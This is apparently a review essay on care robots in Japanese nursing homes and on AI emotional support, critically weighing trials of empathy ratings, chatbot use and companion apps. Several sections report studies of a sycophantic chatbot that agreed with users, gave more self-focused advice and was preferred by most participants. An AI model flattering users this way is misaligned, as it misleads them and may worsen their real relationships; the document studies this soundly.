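Wright told Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that the care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though more than 80% of them had back pain, which should have made Hug the easiest to accept. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". The staff at Sakura showed their concern for residents partly through how they lifted them, so they didn't neatly separate the work of care from the concern.

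Residents didn't necessarily agree with the staff. Anne Allison's review of James Wright's book notes that some residents didn't mind the robots or actively welcomed them, especially PARO, and that the objections came from staff. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) argues that PARO may have served residents better than either the staff or Wright recognised. *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan* (Marshall, 2023) takes the book to show that robots were of little use to residents unless staff joined in.

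When Sakura's staff rejected the robots, they spoke a lot about touch and closeness. They probably already had this standard of care, and the robots gave them a reason to state it. Danely, who studied unpaid family carers in Japan, heard much the same language from people who never mentioned robots, and many of Sakura's staff had looked after relatives before they took the job.

Wright also saw the robots when they were new, and six weeks at Sakura may have been too short to show what Hug is like once staff are good at using it. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) compared homes that had just received Hug with one that had used it for more than two years. At a new home, a transfer took 4.6 minutes in the second week and 3.0 in the fifth. It took 1.5 minutes at the experienced home, where staff used Hug for 60 of 62 transfers. The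 researchers suggest that carers under less physical strain have more time to talk to the person they are lifting. However, the study covered only three homes and a handful of residents, and a home where staff hated Hug would not have kept using it long enough to count as experienced.

The study didn't investigate whether staff at the experienced home had once found Hug disrespectful and later stopped minding. Its questions about the device covered physical burden, mental capacity during transfers and communication. If the staff had stopped minding, their standards for respectful care may have changed, or they may have discovered that the machine was gentler than it looked.

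Larger studies are more favourable to robots. Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 survey of nursing homes to compare places where local governments had planned more robot subsidies with places where they had planned fewer, because subsidy plans shouldn't depend on how well a particular home treats its staff. Homes that adopted robots had less trouble keeping workers. They also had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, according to Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, with all the growth among staff on flexible, often part-time, contracts. These effects are surprisingly large given the small subsidies, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

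Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that staff in homes with robots shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. They also found less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure ulcers in these homes, but more falls where homes used mobility robots.

These findings may conflict less with Wright's than they seem to. Lee and colleagues found that monitoring robots had the strongest link with staffing, and Sakura's trials didn't include one. A sensor saves carers the time they would spend checking on sleeping residents, while a carer has to be in the room with Pepper. Survey data also can't show how staff felt about the work, and Wright's findings come from one home, which may not be typical.

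### Deception, lost contact and lost practice

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in a 2006 paper, "In the hands of machines?", that robot companions depend on deception. People want others to love them, and it isn't enough for them merely to believe that someone does. On this view, an older person who feels loved by a robot has made a mistake, and whoever gave them the robot was counting on it. (Whether a machine could ever really care is a separate dispute.)

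The best reply is that comfort doesn't have to rest on a false belief. People cry at films without thinking that anyone has died. Hyodol owners often liken the doll to a friend or grandchild, but they can do this while knowing it is a doll. The Queensland trial supports this reply a little, because a resident who enjoys a motionless plush seal hasn't been deceived by software.

The reply is weakest for the people most likely to get a PARO. Residents in the Queensland trial averaged about 7 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and relatives gave consent for those who couldn't. Someone with dementia that advanced might mistake even the toy for a live animal. PARO's defenders then have to argue that the comfort justifies the mistake, which Sparrow and Sparrow deny. Measuring mood won't settle this, because both sides can accept that the resident feels better.

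Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey were more worried that robots would reduce human contact. In "Granny and the robots" (2012), they pointed out that carers also talk to residents while washing, feeding and lifting them. A home that handed these tasks to machines could meet every physical need and leave people with hardly any human company. Some older people share this worry. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 25 people in London and Osaka about a robot with a language model. They liked the idea of its company but were concerned that it might replace human contact.

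Whether a robot reduces human contact depends on what would have happened without it. Outside the sessions, residents in Queensland were mostly sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep. Someone who would have been alone loses no company by using PARO, and Moyle and colleagues recommend it for times when staff are busy elsewhere. If managers use it that way, PARO doesn't reduce contact. The findings conflict for machines that take over washing and lifting. Wright saw more distance between staff and residents, while Lee and colleagues found more "human touch" work. A better test would count the minutes each resident spends with another person before and after the machine arrives.

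Sharkey and Sharkey also raised concerns about privacy, which talking companions have made more pressing. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* used data from people's interactions with Hyodol to identify those at risk of depression. The method identified most of the people at risk but also flagged many who were not. It could bring help to someone who would never ask for it. But a person who treats the doll like a grandchild may not expect it to help a clinic screen them, and would have good reason to trust it less if nobody had told them.

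The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to robot care because of its possible effect on carers. She argues that people become patient and empathetic partly by looking after others, and that they also learn they will need help themselves one day. If machines take over this work, people may lose the practice and then the ability, which she calls moral deskilling. This objection is the most relevant to whether standards of care are changing, because people who have rarely cared for anyone may find it harder to recognise good care.

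One objection, which Vallor partly accepts, is that exhausted carers don't learn much patience. A machine that does the heavy lifting could leave them with more energy for the person. The evidence so far concerns how staff spend their time, and it is mixed. Wright reports less time spent on skilled conversation, while Lee and colleagues report more on personal care. Wright also says that earlier experience of caring for relatives had changed how some of Sakura's staff wanted to care. This fits Vallor's view that caring shapes the carer, although these staff may have been drawn from the start both to caring for relatives and to that way of working.

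### What the studies measured

Most of this research measures how residents feel and behave, or whether people like the robot. The trials cover agitation, mood, engagement, loneliness and cognition. Research on robots with language models has started with similar questions. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one in a geriatric care institution. A second paper by the same group, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (2025), examined performance, engagement and users' perceptions.

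*Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, published in June 2026, also observes that much of the literature covers resident outcomes or staff attitudes. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 review, found very few quantitative studies that addressed ethics. One of these discussed whether social robots infantilise patients or dehumanise dementia care.

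None of the studies described here measured whether residents, relatives or staff changed their views of what good care is. Wright's fieldwork comes closest, but it recorded what staff valued without testing whether that had changed. A study that tests this may exist, but it isn't among the main trials and meta-analyses.

Accepting a care robot doesn't show that someone's idea of good care has changed. A daughter may be delighted that her father has PARO and still think that good care means a nurse who sits with him. In 2015, the Japanese government set a goal of raising the share of people who want to use robots in providing care from 60% to 80%. Even if the share rose that much, the reason might be that robots had improved or that people couldn't find a human carer. To detect a new standard, researchers could show care workers films of the same resident being lifted by hand and by Hug,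 and ask which is better care and why. They would do this before the device arrives and again two years later.

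## Does support from AI change whom people turn to?

People tend to rate short comforting messages higher when AI wrote them than when a human did, at least if they don't know who wrote them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a meta-analysis that found an average gap of 0.55 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen AI message would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

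Part of this lead may come from consistency. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what someone said. One sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the AI replies in their main sample and 60–83% in a second one, while the human replies varied more. Someone who gets an AI reply every evening might notice this pattern, which can't be seen in a single reply. That could be one reason people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues enjoyed a warm AI less as the month went on, though nobody has tested this.

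The size of AI's lead in empathy ratings also depends on who writes the human replies. In one experiment in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and participants rated AI's replies 0.83 points more empathic on a seven-point scale. In another, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from members of the public whose replies had scored well, and the gap was only 0.18 points. The two experiments used different scenarios, so the better writers may not explain all of the difference.

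### What the AI label does

Telling people that AI wrote a message usually makes them like it less. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), even though AI's messages made people feel more heard overall. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label named a human. The effect came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, so people seem to mind the AI label less when a reply shows understanding.

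One explanation is that people value empathy partly because the other person gives something up to offer it, such as an hour spent listening. Empathy between people also builds a relationship they can draw on later, as the psychologist Desmond Ong points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. But the sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, because participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies thought AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had, and they knew which replies came from AI.

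The label doesn't always matter much, either. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup. In their first experiment, with 641 people, AI's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and human advice scored 3.58. The AI-written advice scored 4.13 when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. The difference was in the usual direction, but the label's overall effect did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. These raters were judging advice about an imaginary breakup, while Rubin's participants received replies about their own lives, and the label plausibly matters more to someone who wants to be cared about.

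People who rate AI's replies highly may still turn to humans. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose on each round whether a human or an AI would reply. Participants chose the human 57–62% of the time, depending on the study, even though they rated the AI replies they received higher than the human ones. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of this research by Ong and colleagues, also concludes that people still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

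### When people don't get the listener they chose

In most of this research, either the researchers decided who would reply or everyone got the source they asked for. In ordinary life, people often want support from one source and get it from another. Someone who would rather talk to their sister may use ChatGPT because she is asleep. Shi and colleagues designed two experiments to study this mismatch.

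Participants first recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would prefer to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them an AI or human listener and told them which kind they had. Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and AI and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience.

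Most people chose the AI over a stranger (70% in the first experiment and 63% in the second). Wenger and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because a live conversation with a stranger raises more fear of judgment than reading one written reply. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgmental than a stranger and about as supportive. Those who chose a human expected both to be equally judgmental but the person to be much more supportive.

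AI's advantage was mostly among people who had wanted AI. In that group, those who got AI were 1.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human, and they found their listener more empathic. People who had wanted a human but got AI did not find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable than others found the human listeners. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the AI's replies for empathy and found no difference between the two groups, so people seem to have reacted differently to similar replies.

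The paper's title slightly overstates this by calling AI support "better only when chosen". People who had wanted a human were still about half a point more satisfied if they got AI than if they got one, though the difference was clear only when the researchers combined both experiments. The human listeners were also strangers typing under a time limit, and they averaged 15 words a message, compared with 57 for the AI.

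After the conversation, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Among those who had just talked to AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues describe this as path dependence, meaning that an earlier experience or choice makes the same choice more likely later. The pattern held whether people had first wanted AI or a human.

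The group sizes in the paper make it possible to work out what each group had wanted beforehand. Those earlier preferences suggest that the two percentages don't show five minutes with AI winning people over to it.

| Listener they got | Wanted AI before | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The share choosing AI barely rose among people who talked to AI, but fell by about 17 percentage points among people who talked to a human. Most of the gap therefore came from people becoming more open to human strangers. This change was reasonable, since they found their listeners less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

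The comparison is rough. The first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", and every group had a conversation, so some answers might have changed without one. Assignment wasn't fully random, because people who couldn't be paired with a human within three minutes got the AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an essay by most of the same researchers, claims that path dependence is "meaningfully greater" with AI than in human relationships. The table is hard to reconcile with that claim, because a short conversation with a person changed people's choices more. This may be because many participants already knew what a chatbot was like, while few had recently told a kind stranger about the worst part of their month.

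Participants also answered right after the conversation. The shift may not last, since a single session with a warm AI had no detectable effect a month later in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### A month of daily conversations

To see whether longer use changes preferences, Shi and colleagues turned to a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Participants in the United States used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three kinds of topic with three ways of talking to ChatGPT: typing, speaking to a neutral voice, or speaking to a more expressive one.

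One third of participants got a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life". Another third got a non-personal prompt, such as a question about how historical events shaped modern technology. The rest could talk about anything. The trial mainly measured loneliness, social life and dependence on AI, but participants also reported in surveys whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues".

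Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. Almost all of the change came from people who could talk about their own lives.

| Topic of conversation | Chose AI, start to end | Chose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
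| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

At the end of the month, 43.2% of the personal group chose AI, about 2.3 times the 19.0% in the non-personal group. Shi and colleagues compare the groups by odds, meaning the share who chose AI divided by the share who didn't. The odds were 0.76 in the personal group and 0.235 in the non-personal group, a ratio of about 3.2. After adjusting for what people had chosen at the start and how they talked to ChatGPT, they estimate the odds ratio at 3.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.09 to 4.38. The odds ratio is noticeably larger than the ratio of percentages because choosing AI was common.

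The open-ended group's odds of choosing AI were 2.25 times the non-personal group's. The personal group's odds of choosing a human were a little over half the non-personal group's (odds ratio 0.56). The open-ended group's shift away from humans did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

The open-ended group's result is the most relevant to everyday use. Only about 10% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet the rise in people choosing AI was nearly as large. This gives some support to the essay's main argument that people often "stumble into" emotional support from AI while using it for something else. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague it is for, and get a sympathetic answer. But people in the trial were told to talk to ChatGPT every day, so they didn't stumble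 into emotional support in quite the way the essay describes.

### How far the trial can be trusted

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the only human option was a stranger, and few people have to choose between ChatGPT and a stranger when they are upset. Their trial didn't limit the human option to strangers, which probably helps explain why over 80% of people chose a human at the start. The drop in that share is more worrying than anything in the experiments, because participants could have had friends and partners in mind.

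But the drop could partly reflect people who switched from choosing a human to "no preference", which was one of the available answers. The drop would include them even if they were just as happy to call a friend as before. The published totals don't show how many people made this switch.

All of these results are also stated preferences, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody recorded whom participants turned to when something went wrong. A person who chose AI on a survey after a month of pleasant conversations might still phone a brother after a bad day at work, and one who said they preferred people might open ChatGPT because it is available.

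The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis includes only 981 (39%). The researchers excluded people who missed daily tasks or surveys, or who barely used the chatbot. Some loss is unavoidable in a month-long study, but the people most likely to drop out may be those who disliked talking to ChatGPT. If so, the results describe people who were willing to talk to it for a month.

Dropout may also have made the groups less alike. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce differences that large in fewer than one trial in a hundred. A likely explanation is that people who didn't want to discuss their private lives with a machine were more likely to leave the personal group than the non-personal one.

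The odds ratio of 3.03 may overstate the effect because the two groups, which ended up 24 points apart, were already 11 points apart at the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, but a single yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of how someone feels about confiding in AI. The changes within each group (up 11.6 points and down 1.2) are a safer guide to the size of the effect. Even these could be too large if the people who stayed in the personal group were the most open to changing their minds.

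Because no group went without AI, Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain some changes over the month. This is a serious problem for interpreting the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9%, but less of one for comparing topics, because all three groups were studied over the same month. The non-personal group hardly changed, so the time of year probably didn't lead everyone to turn to AI more.

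The more important missing comparison is a group that spent five minutes a day on the same personal prompts with another person or a diary. Without such a group, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from AI and how much from a month of daily reflection. The instructions may also have contributed, since people whom researchers pay to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT for a month may reasonably conclude that doing so is normal.

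Still, the trial is decent evidence that a month of personal conversations makes some people more willing to take personal matters to AI. Kirk and colleagues similarly found greater interest in AI companionship after a month with a warm AI. The evidence that people turn away from other humans is weaker.

### A new option or a new want?

People who start turning to AI for support may want the same things from a listener as before, but have learned that AI provides more of them than they thought. Similarly, someone can start going to a new café because the coffee is better than they expected, without their taste in coffee having changed.

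Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In the experiments, people rated AI's emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale after five minutes with it. Those who had wanted a human came to rate it as highly as those who chose AI had at the start. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports a similar pattern across six studies with 3,341 people. Participants expected little empathy from AI, so it was more likely than a human to exceed their expectations, and they worried less about being judged by it. The researchers add that expectations may shift with experience. If surprise drives the effect, the effect should fade as people learn what chatbots can do.

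The trial fits too, since people who talked about history and technology learned little about how AI handles private worries, and their preferences hardly moved. Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chats contained more validation and empathy from the AI were more likely to choose AI afterwards. That is weaker evidence, because someone who already wants support will tend to draw out those replies. (Validating a feeling is also not the same as agreeing with everything a user says, which is the problem with sycophantic AI.)

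Learning about AI doesn't so easily explain why fewer people chose a human. Participants could choose both, so someone who discovered that ChatGPT was good at giving support could still have chosen a human as well. Perhaps they thought the question was about their favourite option, or had come to want something that people are worse at providing, such as an instant answer or a listener with no opinion of them. Or they may have begun to think less of the support they got from friends, which would be a change in their view of people and possibly in their standards.

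Shi and colleagues came close to a test that could distinguish these possibilities. Before the conversation, participants rated how important emotional support, freedom from judgment, good advice and confidentiality were in choosing a listener. The published procedure doesn't include repeating these questions afterwards. If people had learned only about AI, their ratings of AI should change but their importance ratings should not. If they had started to want something different, the importance ratings should change too, for example with freedom from judgment rising above emotional support. Adding those questions to a month-long trial would take little extra work.

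Path dependence can build up even if what people want doesn't change. Suppose the woman who would have called her sister about a row at work tells ChatGPT instead. The next time they speak, her sister doesn't know about the row and needs more explained before she can help. After a few months of this, ChatGPT may be the easier choice, partly because her sister has had fewer chances to help. The essay predicts this kind of drift, and Ong worries that people who always take problems to AI won't develop the skills to handle them. Neither the experiments nor the trial followed anyone's friendships closely enough to show whether this drift happens.

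To interrupt this process, the essay proposes requiring chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support, encourage them to share the same worry with someone they know, and limit what the chatbots remember from emotional conversations. The second idea has some indirect support, since a few minutes with a kind stranger made many people in the experiments more willing to talk to one again. The limit on memory looks less promising because memory added little to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

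## Does AI change how people judge the care of other people?

A woman who tells ChatGPT about her arguments at work may begin to find her sister a poor listener, even though her sister listens as well as before. This would be a contrast effect, in which comparing two things makes them seem more different. Someone who confides in software may also come to see other people as slightly more like software. This would be an assimilation effect, in which people's view of one thing moves towards their view of another.

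Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, use an established theory to explain when each one happens. If an example seems typical of a category, people's view of the whole category shifts towards it. For instance, people who have just thought about a politician in a scandal trust politicians in general less. If the example is too extreme to seem typical, people use it as a standard for comparison instead. They rate themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, but as more athletic after a comparison with a former racing driver.

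With AI, the result should also depend on which quality someone is judging. Chatbots seem more patient than most people, so contrast should make people look impatient, though assimilation could lead someone to expect more patience from strangers. Chatbots also seem to have fewer feelings than people, or none, so assimilation should make people seem to have fewer feelings, though contrast could make human feelings stand out more.

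### When a chatbot seems more understanding

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for something like contrast in five studies with 3,075 US adults. They published their plans for each study in advance. Most of the studies compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which agreed with users and supported their reasoning, with a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people by default, the researchers had it revise each neutral reply to remove any remaining validation.

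In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be to them, either from someone close or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two versions and rated the support they got. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from sycophantic AI than from neutral AI |
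|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and practical advice | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People looked to friends and family mainly for emotional and esteem support, the same two areas where the sycophantic AI most outperformed the neutral one. But neither study compared talking with AI to talking with a friend, so they don't show that the sycophantic AI was as good as a friend at providing either kind of support.

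In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally go to for advice, discussed their situation with one of the AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

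An effect of 0.18 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic AI would expect more effort about 55% of the time. The effect also doesn't have to come from contrast. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that he was right to skip his brother's wedding. He may now hold that view more firmly, and he is probably right to expect that his mother will need more persuading. The participants didn't have the conversation as part of the study, so we can't tell whether those who expected more effort were mistaken.

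### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most important because it lasted long enough for people to see their friends between conversations with the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI at all. Those with an AI had four conversations a week for three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, each about something possibly unwise that they had done or might do, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

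People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI (d = 0.20). Satisfaction was a planned but exploratory measure. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from close friends and family over advice from their AI was also weaker, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

Several other measures showed no clear difference between these two groups:

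- how much time they spent with other people
- how well they felt other people understood them
- intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that one might be wrong
- how favourably they rated themselves against the average person.

The second result on this list doesn't fit well with a simple contrast effect. If the sycophantic AI had made friends seem less understanding, people should have felt less understood by them, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (d = −0.08). The results together fit a rise in standards quite well, because people thought their friends understood them about as well as before but were a little less satisfied with what they got. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, writing that sycophantic AI can "raise the bar" for human relationships.

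They also tested which feelings might link the AI to the drop in satisfaction. The neutral group felt that the humans in their lives understood them better than the AI did, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, or about 0.08 of the 0.19 points. How well people felt the AI understood them did not account for the difference on its own.

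The researchers conclude that the effect depended on how nearly the AI matched the people in a user's life. On this view, someone with an exceptionally understanding sister could enjoy a sycophantic chatbot and stay just as happy with her, because she would still be far more understanding than the chatbot. But someone whose friends are only fairly good listeners would notice that the chatbot was almost as good as they were.

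This is plausible, but the analysis is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The lead is people's rating of the AI minus their rating of their friends, and which AI they used mainly changed the rating of their friends. People who feel that their friends understand them less are probably less satisfied with their social lives whether or not they use AI. That link could make the lead seem to explain the drop in satisfaction even if the comparison with AI played no part. It would also explain why ratings of the AI alone did not account for the drop. Analysing the two ratings separately would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would an experiment that changed how the AI compared with a person's friends.

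A more worrying possibility is that people's interactions actually got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice, and that people who received it had stronger intentions to act on it. A woman who follows advice to refuse a friend a favour may get a cold reply, and then accurately report that her week with friends was less satisfying. They describe the change as perceptual, not behavioural, because people spent as much time with others as before. But the amount of time doesn't show how well it went, and the study didn't hold the friends' behaviour constant.

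The researchers also tested one other explanation, that the AI turned users against the people they were in conflict with. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make users blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. Three weeks of such conversations might have these effects, but the study provides no evidence that they do.

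### Less satisfied than whom?

The main comparison is between two kinds of AI, so the difference of 0.19 points could mean that the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or that the neutral AI raised it, perhaps because its balanced advice helped some people settle a quarrel. A comparison with the group without AI should have shown which explanation was right, but that group answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured satisfaction every week. The main paper gives no satisfaction figure for this group.

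We also can't learn much from the comparison about ordinary chatbots, which are probably less flattering than the sycophantic version and more flattering than the neutral one. If so, switching between an ordinary chatbot and either version would have a smaller effect than the one in the trial. Although the paper's title says human interaction comes to feel more effortful "over time", the researchers measured expected effort after one conversation.

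Still, people may seek out the kind of AI that compares best with their friends. In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, so training a chatbot on such choices would make it more sycophantic. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

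I think the trial is the best available evidence that AI can affect how people feel about the company of others, and it points to a small effect. It doesn't establish that people's standards have changed, because worse interactions or a helpful neutral AI would produce much the same result.

### When a machine seems to have feelings

In their study of assimilation, Kim and McGill argue that when AI seems to understand and express emotions, people see more of a mind in it and begin to place it closer to human beings. Because they still think it has less of a mind than a person, their view of people drops slightly. Kim and McGill call this dehumanisation, though they mean something mild. One of their questionnaires measures it by how strongly respondents agree that people are superficial, or "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

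In the five main experiments, participants watched a video or read a description, then answered questions or made a choice. No experiment had participants talk with an AI. Three measured how participants would treat workers.

| What participants saw | How they treated workers | AI seemed more emotional | AI seemed less emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 | 2.64 |
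| An article on AI's emotional abilities, or on its emotional limits | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about poor conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| A customer-service assistant that adapts to customers' feelings, or one that summarises their details | Gave a $0.25 bonus to a fund for the mental health of service staff | 37% | 50% |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment were meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, tiny capsule rooms as a dormitory, and wristbands that tracked workers' every movement. Support for all three was higher after the dancing video, although the difference for the wristbands was not statistically significant. General attitudes to people were about the same in both groups, so the dancing robot doesn't seem to have made participants dislike people.

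In the other two experiments, participants also placed AI and a person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who read about AI's emotional abilities put AI at 41 and a person at 78. Those who read about its limits put AI at 27 and a person at 83. The two groups' ratings differed by 14 points for AI and 5 points for a person, both in the direction that assimilation predicts.

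Another experiment, with 651 people, tested whether any impressive AI would have this effect. Participants read about a virtual therapist, a program for diagnosing illness, or a simpler program that summarised survey answers. Those who read about the therapist scored 3.12 out of 7 for dehumanisation, compared with 2.92 for the diagnostic program and 2.86 for the survey program. The last two scores did not clearly differ. This suggests that apparent emotion matters more than apparent intelligence, which makes the finding relevant to companion chatbots.

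### A robot with X-ray vision

In one experiment, Kim and McGill reversed the effect. They showed 451 people the same videos of the dancing robot and the parkour robot, and told half of them that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among people given the ordinary description, those who saw the robot dance dehumanised others more than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99). Among people told about the superhuman vision, those who saw it dance dehumanised others less (2.83 against 3.16).

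The theory predicts this result. A dancing robot that sees X-rays is too strange to count as roughly human, so people contrast humans with it, and humans seem more human by comparison. The result is also evidence against the rival explanation that people think less of humans because machines outdo them, since the more powerful robot should then have caused more dehumanisation.

LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* introduces the research by saying that the more humanlike these machines are, the more likely we are to mistreat people. The X-ray experiment shows that this is too simple, as the page later acknowledges. It is hard to say how the experiment applies to chatbots. A chatbot that talks warmly and knows more than any doctor or lawyer might seem superhuman, or just like a very well-read friend. We can't tell which from the diagnostic program, because it was clever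 without seeming emotional.

Some of the comparison texts weaken the evidence. According to the article about AI's limits, AI can't feel emotions as people do and lacks "intrinsic human empathy". Reading this may have raised readers' opinion of people, in which case the other article may not have lowered it. The description of the less emotional customer-service assistant mentioned passing customers on to a human operator, which may have made readers think of the staff before anyone asked them to donate. A glowing article about AI might also make readers like Amazon more because Amazon is a technology company.

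The dancing robot experiment has fewer of these problems, since both groups saw the same robot and read the same description of it. I'd put more weight on that experiment, though it measured opinions about imaginary workplaces. All the measures came within minutes of the video or text, and Kim and McGill say only that the change in attitudes is at least temporary. Someone who uses a warm chatbot every day might see people as more machinelike each month, or might get used to the chatbot and stop thinking of it as humanlike.

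These experiments cover the care people give, which Ibrahim and colleagues' trial mostly left out. Keeping the 25 cents means doing a little less for someone else, whereas being slightly less satisfied with friends is a change in how a person views the care they receive.

### The effort of keeping friends

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts by 1,984 people who had chosen to use Replika, an AI companion. They compared posts from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum with posts by similar people who used ordinary chatbots, voice assistants or neither. The Replika users' later posts contained more language about relationships, but also more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, than expected from the comparison groups.

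The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions and concluded that a companion that is always available raises the "perceived cost" of human relationships. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, goes further in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, saying, "Over time, people stop reaching out."

This is an interpretation of the interviews, since nobody measured how much effort people felt their friendships took. One young woman's account fits it well. She no longer saw the need for a circle of friends because, she said, "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put human contact first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Yet she also said that Replika didn't understand her as fully as a real person would. In her case, at least, people had just become more trouble than Replika. That changed whom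 she turned to, but not necessarily what she expected of a friend.

Other interviewees found human contact harder because people disapproved of their AI companions. Some said people reacted badly when they mentioned their companions, or that their families complained about how much they used them. For one man, however, a chatbot made a friendship easier. His conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he practised on a fictional character who resembled her, and found that this helped him get his thoughts in order.

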